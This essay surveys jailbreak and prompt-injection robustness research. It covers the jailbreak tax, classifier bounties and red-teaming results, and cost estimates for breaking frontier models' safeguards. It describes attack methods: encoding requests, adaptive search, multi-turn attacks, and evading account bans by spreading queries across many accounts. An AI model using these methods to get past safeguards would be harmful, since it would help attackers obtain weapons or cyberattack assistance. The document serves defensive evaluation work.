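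tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy under the jailbreak) / accuracy without safeguards

Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade, so "The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight jailbreaks on models made to refuse mathematics and biology questions with known answers. Llama 3.1 70B normally scored 93.9% on grade-school mathematics. One jailbreak got past the refusals but lowered that score by about 91%, to roughly 8%. Other jailbreaks had almost no effect on accuracy. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much it reduced accuracy, so an attack with a 100% success rate can still return mostly wrong answers.

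For a defender, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken looks like a second margin behind the first, but it seems to be shrinking. Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost about the same share of their accuracy as smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own models with 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks and found that more capable models lost less. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%.

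Most of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the question in a code, and a stronger model can decode it without getting confused. Zhu's team also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best, as a determined attacker would. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%, and it got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

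Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the jailbreak tax in a safety case, though it hasn't vanished everywhere. Averaged over all the models, the tax was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. It was 40% in a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 on a longer agentic task. If that figure holds up, a jailbreak gives an attacker nearly all of the model's ability to supply a fact, but much less of its ability to complete a long project.

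The tax doesn't help against prompt injection, because the attacker wants the agent to take an action, such as sending a file, and the tests counted an attack as successful only when the agent did so. The tax is therefore no reason to discount the results for ten of the twelve defenses.

### Combined defenses and rules outside the model

Another reply is that some of the twelve defenses were research prototypes, though Model Armor is a commercial product. The same reply holds that companies deploy several layers at once, and Nasr and colleagues have some evidence on layering. Their adaptive search broke MetaSecAlign alone 96% of the time, with a median of 37 queries. Adding PIGuard lowered the success rate to 64% and raised the median to 93 queries, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 73% to 38%. Adding PromptGuard instead left the attack's success rate at 95%.

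Deep and colleagues got a better result by combining defenses. Each of five model-based defenses failed when used alone. With all five combined, only 23 of 5,000 attacks succeeded, and those extracted only fragments of the chatbot's instructions. Adding a simple program that blocks any answer containing text from those instructions stopped the leaks, and set-ups with that program leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

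The count of zero leaks is less impressive than it looks, because the program's filter blocks answers that contain the secret text, and the scoring counts a leak only if the answer contains that same text. An answer that rewrote a password in some reversible way would pass the filter and go uncounted. Rando and colleagues had warned about defenses that resemble their judges, and this is a clear example. Most of the team also works for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defenses.

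The more promising approach is to let ordinary software decide which actions an agent may take, whatever the model has read. Progent, one such system, checks every action against a set of rules. Narisetty and colleagues tested it independently and found that it cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They call this one small data point, because they used a weak 7-billion-parameter model and a single hand-written attack.

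Nasr's team left out defenses in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the team's attacks would certainly have failed in most scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks. One of them, CaMeL, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and its designers reported no successful injections of the kind it covers. The finding that all twelve defenses broke therefore applies to defenses that depend on a model reacting correctly to hostile text. It is weak evidence about rules enforced outside the model, which have had far less adaptive testing.

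These rules offer little help against jailbreaks for weapons information. A program can stop an agent from sending money to a stranger because sending money is a distinct action that needs permission. When a user asks about a nerve agent, the harm is in the text itself, so something still has to judge what the text means.

### Margins that change with each release

Even results from adaptive attacks can go out of date when a new model is released. Franco's update added Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. The two attack families tested on all three models succeeded 2.7% of the time against Fable 5, 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1. The success rate of persuasive rewording, which needs no search, rose from 0.4% on Fable 5 to 7.6% on Fable 5.1.

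Some of that rise may come from a newer attacker model, which Franco used only against Fable 5.1. Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44% of the attempts. When it did answer, tree search broke it about as often as it broke Opus 4.8 (9.7% against 10.1%). An empty reply still protects, but it works like a threshold margin. The study didn't measure how many harmless requests Fable 5 would also have left unanswered.

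A better attacker can also succeed more often with the same number of queries. Kurakin and colleagues tested different models as attackers against Gemini 4 Argon. Three older Gemini models failed in all 100 scenarios within 150 queries, while Argon attacking itself succeeded in 13. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, replacing the older attackers with Argon raised the success rate from 23–27% to 66%. The team had switched off the defenses outside the model, and the attacker's goals were harmless actions, so these figures don't describe the deployed product.

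Earlier the same autumn, attacks that people had found in a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. A developer who relied on that rate would have missed the 34 scenarios that Argon broke with 320 queries each. The number of queries needed to break a safeguard is a more informative measure, but it applies only to the attacker that sent them, so the developer would have to measure it again whenever a stronger attacker becomes available.

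## Bounties and timed red-teaming of classifier-guarded models

Developers can measure an attacker's effort directly by paying people to break a safeguard and recording how long they take. Anthropic has done this repeatedly with its Constitutional Classifiers. The criterion for success changed from test to test, so "no universal jailbreak" does not always mean the same thing.

### How the classifiers work

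*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a written list of what the guarded model may and may not help with. The version for chemical weapons, for example, forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. The list includes permitted topics to limit over-refusal.

A language model with no refusal training then writes requests and answers on every topic in the list. The team expands this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and adds harmless requests from contractors. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new training data without waiting for real attacks.

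The team trains two language models on this data as classifiers. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the guarded model writes it and, after every token, estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the cut-off, the system stops the answer. Larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate, which fits Ball and colleagues' concern about filters much smaller than the models they guard.

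### The prototype bounty

For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people, chosen from 800 applicants, to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind a prototype of the classifiers. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues count 183 participants as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Based on usage logs and participants' own reports, the team estimates 4,720 hours of work over two months, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the team claims only "over 3,000" hours.

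An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail of an average answer from a model without safeguards. To be universal, a jailbreak had to get such answers to all ten questions, and none of the 113 submitted reports did. Nine reports got answers to more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail instead of half, no report got more than five answers, and no participant got more than six with all their reports combined.

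One report did appear to succeed, but only because a bug let users see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count it against the classifiers. That is reasonable for a test of the classifiers, though a real attacker could exploit a flaw in either the classifier or the software around it.

The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Participants reworded questions until they sounded innocent, or drew out very long answers that earned points through volume, so some of the successes were worth little. The payments may also have hidden some danger, because participants earned their money at half the detail and had no reason to push further.

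The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. The test therefore shows that a very wide threshold margin can produce a large cost margin, but not how much of that cost margin would remain at a tolerable rate of over-refusal.

Sharma and colleagues also estimate what the result means for a weapons project, using a simplified model of the project as a sequence of steps. They assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at all steps of a ten-step project is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But this calculation allows only one attempt per step, and an attacker who failed could try again the next day. It also gives every step the same chance of success, although the questions differed a lot in difficulty.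 Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest.

### A fixed test and a public challenge

The team then rebuilt the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, with many more harmless examples and new cut-offs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanies the paper, reports an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate in ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000.

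This test had a lower bar for success than the bounty. An answer needed to cover only 25% of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer, including at least two harmful ones. That favors the attacker, so the 4.4% success rate is conservative in this respect, but it is less conservative in two others. Sharma and colleagues chose the cut-offs that blocked the most attacks in their own jailbreak dataset, within limits on over-refusal, so new attacks might do somewhat better. The test was also static, although 5,681 of the prompts used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data. Someone working through the list of prompts would get an answer about once in 23 tries, but no single technique worked on all ten questions.

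From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded model online. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and checked whether the two shared enough detail. Participants had to get detailed answers to all eight questions to clear the challenge, and had to do so with a universal jailbreak to win the top prize.

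Anthropic counts 339 participants who cleared at least one question. They held more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four individuals or teams did on the sixth and seventh. The company judged one of the four jailbreaks universal. It called another borderline, because the participant had to feed in parts of an answer and rework the jailbreak for some questions. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

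All four winners got detailed answers to every question, so the count of one depends on how "universal" is defined. The definition matters to someone with a long project, but much less to someone who needs eight answers.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in deployment it would update them and investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. For its deployed classifiers, Anthropic has added offline monitoring, a bounty program and threat-intelligence partnerships to find universal jailbreaks quickly.

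### The successor

Further testing found a weakness in the first design. Its output classifier checked the answer without the request, so an answer in agreed code words could look harmless. Glukhov and colleagues' theorem about filters that see only the output predicts this kind of failure. However, two attacks that used such disguises cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between those two results suggests that a better disguise would reduce performance less.

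In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the request and the answer together. It used 50% more compute. They then put a lighter screen in front of it, so that only suspicious exchanges reached the exchange classifier. In the final version the screen is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal signals. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Ball and colleagues' theorem does not cover the probe, because it reads the model's internal activity.

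About 5.5% of traffic reaches the second stage, where the system blocks an exchange if a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's score is too high. Because the probe can't block anything by itself, the team can set a low threshold for flagging.

Anthropic ran paid red-teaming on all four designs. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They also count the attacks that reach that level on all eight:

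| Design | Attempts | High-risk finds | Answered all eight | Running cost (first generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. The one high-risk find took 30 hours.

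The 40-fold reduction in compute in the paper's abstract compares the final design with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four designs. Compared with the first generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. The drop in refusals also depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% of queries to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues measured a first-generation rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one.

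The last design's rate of one high-risk find in 198,000 attempts is the lowest in the table, but there are too few finds to rank the designs with confidence. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk finds on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage design's rate, they would produce 1.7 on average, and one or none nearly half the time. For the last two designs, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave red-teamers sample questions with their grading rubrics. Those changes probably helped the attackers, so the later designs may be better than the raw rates suggest. The evidence that the newer classifiers use much less compute is far stronger than the evidence that the last one is harder to break.

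According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, with substantial effort and automated tools. This matters more than the differences between the rows because it shows that universal jailbreaks were possible for that design, even though no bounty participant found one.

The definition of success also changed. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions, whereas Sharma and colleagues required a "vast majority". An attack that answers six of eight questions meets the looser definition, so the one high-risk finding against the final design could count as a universal jailbreak, although Cunningham and colleagues report none.

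OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) called for one prompt that would get answers to ten biological and chemical questions in a fresh chat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, offered $25,000 for one prompt that got answers to five questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and private, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants sign non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI raised the reward because nobody had won or because somebody had. OpenAI also doesn't publish how many hours participants spent or how many attempts they made.

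### What bans do to an attacker's budget

The requirement not to trigger moderation is realistic, because each flag brings a real attacker closer to losing their account. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), an automated search broke two classifier systems deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, for a few hundred dollars each and more than 600,000 queries. The search took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans.

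The exemption makes a large difference to what such a search would cost. Suppose the attacker needs Q queries, the classifier flags a share f of them, and the company bans an account after b flags. Then

accounts needed = Q × f / b

An attacker who sends 660,000 queries, has half of them flagged, and loses an account after every 20 flags needs 16,500 accounts. The flag rate and the ban threshold are invented. If identity checks make each new account take an hour to set up, that is 16,500 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. If there are no checks and accounts sell for a dollar each, the bans add only $16,500 to the attacker's costs, which is less than the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues assume a novice might have. So the protection that bans give depends mostly on how hard it is to get another account.

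Bans slow a skilled person working by hand far less than they slow the automated search. In the tests of the final design, red-teamers averaged about 114 attempts an hour, so the find that took 30 hours would correspond to roughly 3,400 attempts. Under the same assumptions, this would take 85 accounts. At an hour per account, the total rises from 30 hours to about 115, which is still a useful increase.

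Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of bans separately. In the main test, the developer doesn't ban red-teamers but tells them when it would have, and adds a time penalty to their score. Actual bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results noisier. To set the penalty, a second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust the penalty for methods that the red team can't legally use.

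A developer can't make b as small as it likes, because ordinary users also set off the classifier. If 0.05% of an ordinary user's queries raise a flag at random, someone who sends 10,000 queries gets five flags on average, and the chance of reaching 20 is below one in a million. This low over-refusal rate makes a strict ban possible, but false flags don't fall at random. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger rise in refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A chemist could collect 20 flags in a few weeks of legitimate work, so the developer needs either human review or a way to verify such users.

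Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts. An attacker who stops at 19 flags per account never gets banned, but needs about 17,400 accounts instead of 16,500. Account fraud on this scale has already happened for a different purpose. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in order to train their own models on the answers. Commercial resellers supplied the access. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed their traffic with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

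Those companies had money, and a classifier for weapons questions would not have flagged their requests, which looked harmless one at a time. A jailbreak search is easier to see because it sets off that classifier constantly. Anthropic traced each copying campaign to a company through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and has built tools to detect coordinated accounts. The UK AI Security Institute likewise recommends looking for suspicious patterns across traffic instead of judging each exchange alone. Once a developer has linked a group of accounts, the limit b applies to the whole group, and opening more accounts no longer helps. How often developers link them is unknown, since only detected campaigns are on record.

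### What no success in H hours means

If successes arrive at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in H hours is e^(−λH), which is about 5% when λH is 3. So if a test finds no success in H hours, we can say with 95% confidence that a success takes at least H/3 hours on average. The final design was tested for 1,736 hours and no attack answered all eight questions, so the bound is about 580 hours. For the prototype, the bound is about 1,080 hours, using the low end of the estimated testing hours.

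The public challenge shows how the constant-rate assumption can fail. No one cleared the eight questions in the first five days. By the same reasoning, the average rate would be at most three successes per five days, or 1.2 over the remaining two days if participants worked at a steady pace. There were four successes in those two days, and an average of 1.2 would produce four or more only about 3% of the time. Participants had learned from their earlier failures, and Anthropic had announced the prizes on the third day, so the first five days were a poor guide to the last two.

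Total hours also don't show how long any one person persisted. The prototype's 4,720 hours average about 26 per active participant. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the only attack that got answers to all eight questions against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. If every jailbreak for some system took one person 100 hours to find, 183 people who each stopped after 26 would find nothing, and the developer could truthfully report thousands of hours without a success. Clymer and colleagues describe a novice who works on a misuse attempt for more than two weeks, longer than the average participant lasted, and they recommend letting red-teamers search for months.

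The bound also applies only to people like the participants and to what they chose to report. The experts who broke the two-stage design were not bounty participants. A participant who could sell a universal jailbreak for more than the $35,000 reward would have a reason not to report it, and the developer would count their hours as unsuccessful attack time.

Developers could fix part of this by publishing each participant's hours instead of the total. A total of 1,736 hours would be good evidence that a safeguard can withstand a persistent attacker if ten people each worked for a month, but almost no evidence if 170 people each gave up after a day.

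## Measuring what a universal jailbreak costs on different models

Bounty results are rarely comparable across models because the participants, rewards and definition of success differ between programs. Two organisations have each applied a single procedure to several developers' models. The UK AI Security Institute records how many hours its own experts need to break a model, and FAR.AI estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend on an automated search.

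### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's attackers work on jailbreaks day to day and have tested models from most of the leading developers. To compare two models released six months apart, the Institute measured how long an expert took to develop a universal jailbreak that made each model comply with most biological misuse requests. This doesn't show whether the answers were correct or whether a novice could have used them. The Institute's other comparisons used a stricter standard, requiring the jailbreak to extract forbidden information about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

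The rise from ten minutes to seven hours comes from the first comparison. Xander Davies, who works on the Institute's red team, gives figures for the other comparisons in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. He says the team needed about five hours to break one model on biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Among recent models from different providers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

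The gap between topics on one model is thirtyfold, nearly as large as the gap between the two models, which were released six months apart. A developer can therefore truthfully report that experts needed hours to break its model even if people online post harmful answers from it on the day of release.

These ratios come from very few successes. If successes against each model arrive at a constant average rate, and the Institute timed one success on each, a fortyfold difference between the two times is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true ratio of anywhere from about 1 to about 1,600. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the difference, because an already public technique broke the first model and the second required a new one. But the figure of 40 is imprecise, and Davies himself calls hours "a pretty rough metric". The experts also improve with practice, which would make the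 later safeguards look weaker than they are.

The Institute attributes the improvement to the effort developers put into safeguards, not to models becoming more capable. Its evidence comes from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, in which scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness across models (R² = 0.097). Robustness was measured as the average success rate of attacks collected from the competition, so the result is about rate margins, not hours.

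### A search with 67 techniques

FAR.AI's test is easier to repeat because a program assembles most of the attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) starts from 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, 21 reinforce it, 17 change the form of the text and six are follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

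The team tested two sets of combinations on Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finishing in July 2026. In the random arm, a program drew 1,000 combinations without regard to what usually works. In the expert-guided arm, one experienced red-teamer specified 500.

The 360 harmful requests were split evenly across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed and that would be dangerous whatever the user's motive. The other half openly stated a harmful aim. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests.

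Running all 1,500 combinations on all the requests would have cost too much, so the team narrowed them down in three rounds. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, kept those that succeeded on at least half, and ran these on all 72. The first round loses few good candidates, since a jailbreak with a true success rate of 75% passes it about 97% of the time.

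| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These counts include any combination that was universal in at least one domain. Most of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, so someone with the same experience would usually need only one or two tries. The main cost for that attacker is acquiring the experience, which FAR.AI doesn't estimate. The random arm found the same weak points, though. Across the ten model-domain pairs for Grok and Gemini, the success rates in the two arms had a rank correlation of 0.93.

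A newer release isn't always harder to break. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

### From a count to a price

FAR.AI's headline prices are about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They come from dividing what the team spent by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The random arm therefore cost roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker needs one jailbreak, not 63, and has to check that it is reliable. An appendix to the report therefore estimates the cost for an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first success:

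cost = c × [K₁ + s(K − K₁)] × V/W × D

The formula multiplies four quantities:

1. **The price of an attempt, c.** This is the average cost of sending one request and receiving the answer.
2. **The attempts per combination.** The attacker first tries each combination K₁ = 8 times and discards it unless at least four attempts work. A share s of combinations passes this screen, and the attacker tests those up to K = 103 times in total. That is how many attempts it takes to distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 85% with conventional error rates.
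3. **The combinations tried before one succeeds, V/W.** V is the number of combinations in the pool. W adds up, over the whole pool, each combination's chance of passing both the screen and the longer test.
4. **The correction for near-duplicates, D.** It is 1 if the successful combinations have no techniques in common and rises as they overlap.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs ten cents, 5% of combinations pass the screen, and W is 20 in a pool of 1,000. The attacker averages 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per combination, which cost about $1.28, and expects to try 50 combinations, for a total of about $64. If D is 2, the formula gives $128.

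The last factor is debatable. Timm and colleagues reason that ten variations on one idea amount to a single weakness, which is harder to find than ten separate ones. But an attacker who tries combinations at random will, on average, find the first of ten that work equally fast whether or not the ten resemble each other. The similarity matters more to the developer, who can block all ten variations with one fix. The factor therefore probably makes the broken models look somewhat harder to attack than they are.

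The report gives these estimates for the random pool, with and without the eight-attempt screen:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
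| Biological | none found | none found | none found | none found |

Screening alone makes the same model five to eleven times cheaper to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* advertises an even lower cost of $24 for Grok's cyber domain, where the formula gives $206. The models' ranking stayed the same under every setting the team tried, but the dollar amounts apply only to a particular way of searching and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

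### The price of a jailbreak nobody found

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, W is zero, so the formula gives an infinite price. FAR.AI instead reports a lower bound of about $14,200, using the same reasoning that turns hours without a success into a minimum average time. After 1,000 failures, we can be 95% confident that at most three combinations in 1,000 are universal, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average. A total of $14,200 works out to about $43 per combination.

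Statisticians call this a censored observation. If a medical study ends after five years with a patient still alive, the researchers know only that the patient survived more than five years. Likewise, the $14,200 depends on when FAR.AI stopped searching. If the team had tried 10,000 combinations without success, the bound would have been about $142,000 for the same models. The "hundredfold gap" in FAR.AI's publicity compares the measured cost of jailbreaking one model with the size of the experiment on another. The bound also can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costs more to jailbreak, since it is the same for both.

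The bound also applies to the average attacker, although the report describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If 0.3% of combinations worked, about a quarter of attackers would find one within their first 100. Since 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, the result doesn't rule out hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks built from FAR.AI's own techniques.

The $14,200 bound is also questionable. At $43 per combination, it matches an attacker who makes all 103 attempts on every combination, at about 41 cents each. An attacker who screens would drop a hopeless combination after eight attempts and spend only about $1,100 on 333 of them. For eight attempts to cost $43, each would have to cost more than $5, but the team's spending on Grok and Gemini works out to no more than 13 cents per attempt. The report also gives the same bound with and without screening, and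 for all four models in biology, even though their prices per attempt presumably differ.

The bound comparable to the $102 and $307 estimates for chemical weapons is therefore probably closer to $1,100, which would reduce the demonstrated gap to about elevenfold for Grok and less than fourfold for Gemini. The true gap could be larger, but 1,000 random combinations can't demonstrate that. The hit rates are much stronger evidence of a difference, since the expert's combinations succeeded 77% of the time on Grok and never in 500 tries on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

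### Attacks that learn from refusals

FAR.AI fixed every combination before testing it and left out adaptive attacks because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. It acknowledges that adaptive attacks do best against the most robust models, where fixed ones stop making progress. The omission matters little for Grok and Gemini, which were already cheap to jailbreak. For the other two models, where the team found no universal jailbreak, an adaptive search might find one and establish its cost.

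Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a security vendor's study of 15 hosted models, compared single prompts with attacks that continue over several turns. The attack success rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2% on Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.7% to 24.7% on GPT-5.4 with the longer attacks. But three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better than the single prompts. In February 2026, the Institute's automated search, which adapted to its targets, also broke classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

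Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Cognitive Revolution's notes on an interview with him. That is far longer than the seven hours the Institute recorded in 2025. But his estimate is one expert's impression, and he doesn't say how many models or attackers it covers.

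Gleave and Davies have similar experience but disagree about whether the effort an attack takes will rise faster than attackers' tools improve. Gleave doubted for a decade that anyone would solve this kind of robustness. He now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker needs detailed help over many turns, because the model has to understand the harmful purpose and keep cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. Davies says that attackers have answered every advance with more sophisticated methods, and he thinks defenders are a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries. Neither the Institute's timings nor FAR.AI's search tests which view is right.

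FAR.AI's 75% bar for success is also higher in practice because of how its automated judges score answers. They counted an answer as a success only if it complied, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful points on a checklist. Compared with human readers on 600 answers, the judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judges to record 75%.

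In biology the judges missed 33%, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67% on average and fail the test. The misses probably cluster on borderline answers, because the judges recorded ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of any on Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI have some independent support, because human readers checked 100 answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks.

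Fable 5's result also reflects a very wide threshold margin. When the team sent the requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's filters rejected every one in all five domains before the model answered. Gleave says that Fable 5 treated his question about how sake is fermented as a biology question and passed it to an older model. The leaderboard doesn't measure over-refusal, so it can't show how much of Fable 5's robustness comes from blocking ordinary users' harmless requests. In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol's filters rejected only 3% of the technical chemistry requests before the model answered, but none of the 1,500 combinations broke it in chemistry either, so its other layers must have provided most of the protection there.

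### Attackers who can choose their model

An attacker who can use any capable model will choose the one that costs least to jailbreak. For chemical weapons in July 2026, that cost was about $102 by FAR.AI's formula, no matter how much it would have cost to break Fable 5. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) concludes that a safeguard at one company isn't enough if the same request succeeds at another.

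How much protection a strong safeguard adds depends on what less protected models can do. If Grok 4.5 could help with a project almost as well as Fable 5, safeguards on Fable 5 would block only the small amount of extra help it offers. If only Fable 5 could help, its safeguards would provide their full protection until the first poorly protected model acquired the same capability, which is when the Institute's "adaptation buffer" would end.

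The Frontier Model Forum has built this idea into its draft rating system for jailbreaks. Like Anthropic's severity scale, the system gives its lowest score to a jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools would. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that those tools include models with fewer safeguards. Scoring this way is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but every poorly protected release then lowers the rated severity of jailbreaks on well-protected models without making the public safer. If each company used that score alone to decide what to fix, none would have a strong reason to improve first.

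In biology, unlike the other domains, the random search failed on all four models. Gemini's filters rejected at least 97% of the biological requests before they reached the model, and Grok's rejected more than 80%, whereas in most other domains both let nearly everything through. Developers can evidently add such protection when they choose to. Gleave attributes the difference to voluntary commitments, which concentrated on biology, and to the line between dangerous and legitimate questions, which is clearer there than in chemistry. The Institute similarly finds it easier to defend against misuse that resembles few legitimate uses.

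FAR.AI proposes its Minimal Standard for Safeguards as a remedy. Under the standard, no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques should reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defenses that other developers already use and describe publicly, so a company that falls short can't claim the problem is unsolved. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

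Strengthening the weakest model would help more than improving the strongest one, so a minimum is a better target than an average. But this version of the standard covers only fixed attacks. A developer could meet it by training against known combinations and still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts, much as the published defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* did well against the attacks their designers expected but not against adaptive ones. FAR.AI plans to update its list of attacks and says that meeting the standard does not make a model secure.

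Which model is weakest can change quickly. Grok 4.5 also came last when it entered the ranking by security vendor F5 Labs in August, while Fable 5 came first (*Capability Is Closing the Open Closed Gap*, 2026). In a later version of the ranking, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third on its high setting.

The ranking of models also depends on the type of attack. In Gray Swan's December tracker, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best results on prompt injection, with attackers compromising them in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases within 15 attempts, iAfrica reports. These rates are for a different kind of attack on newer models, so they don't show whether Google has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

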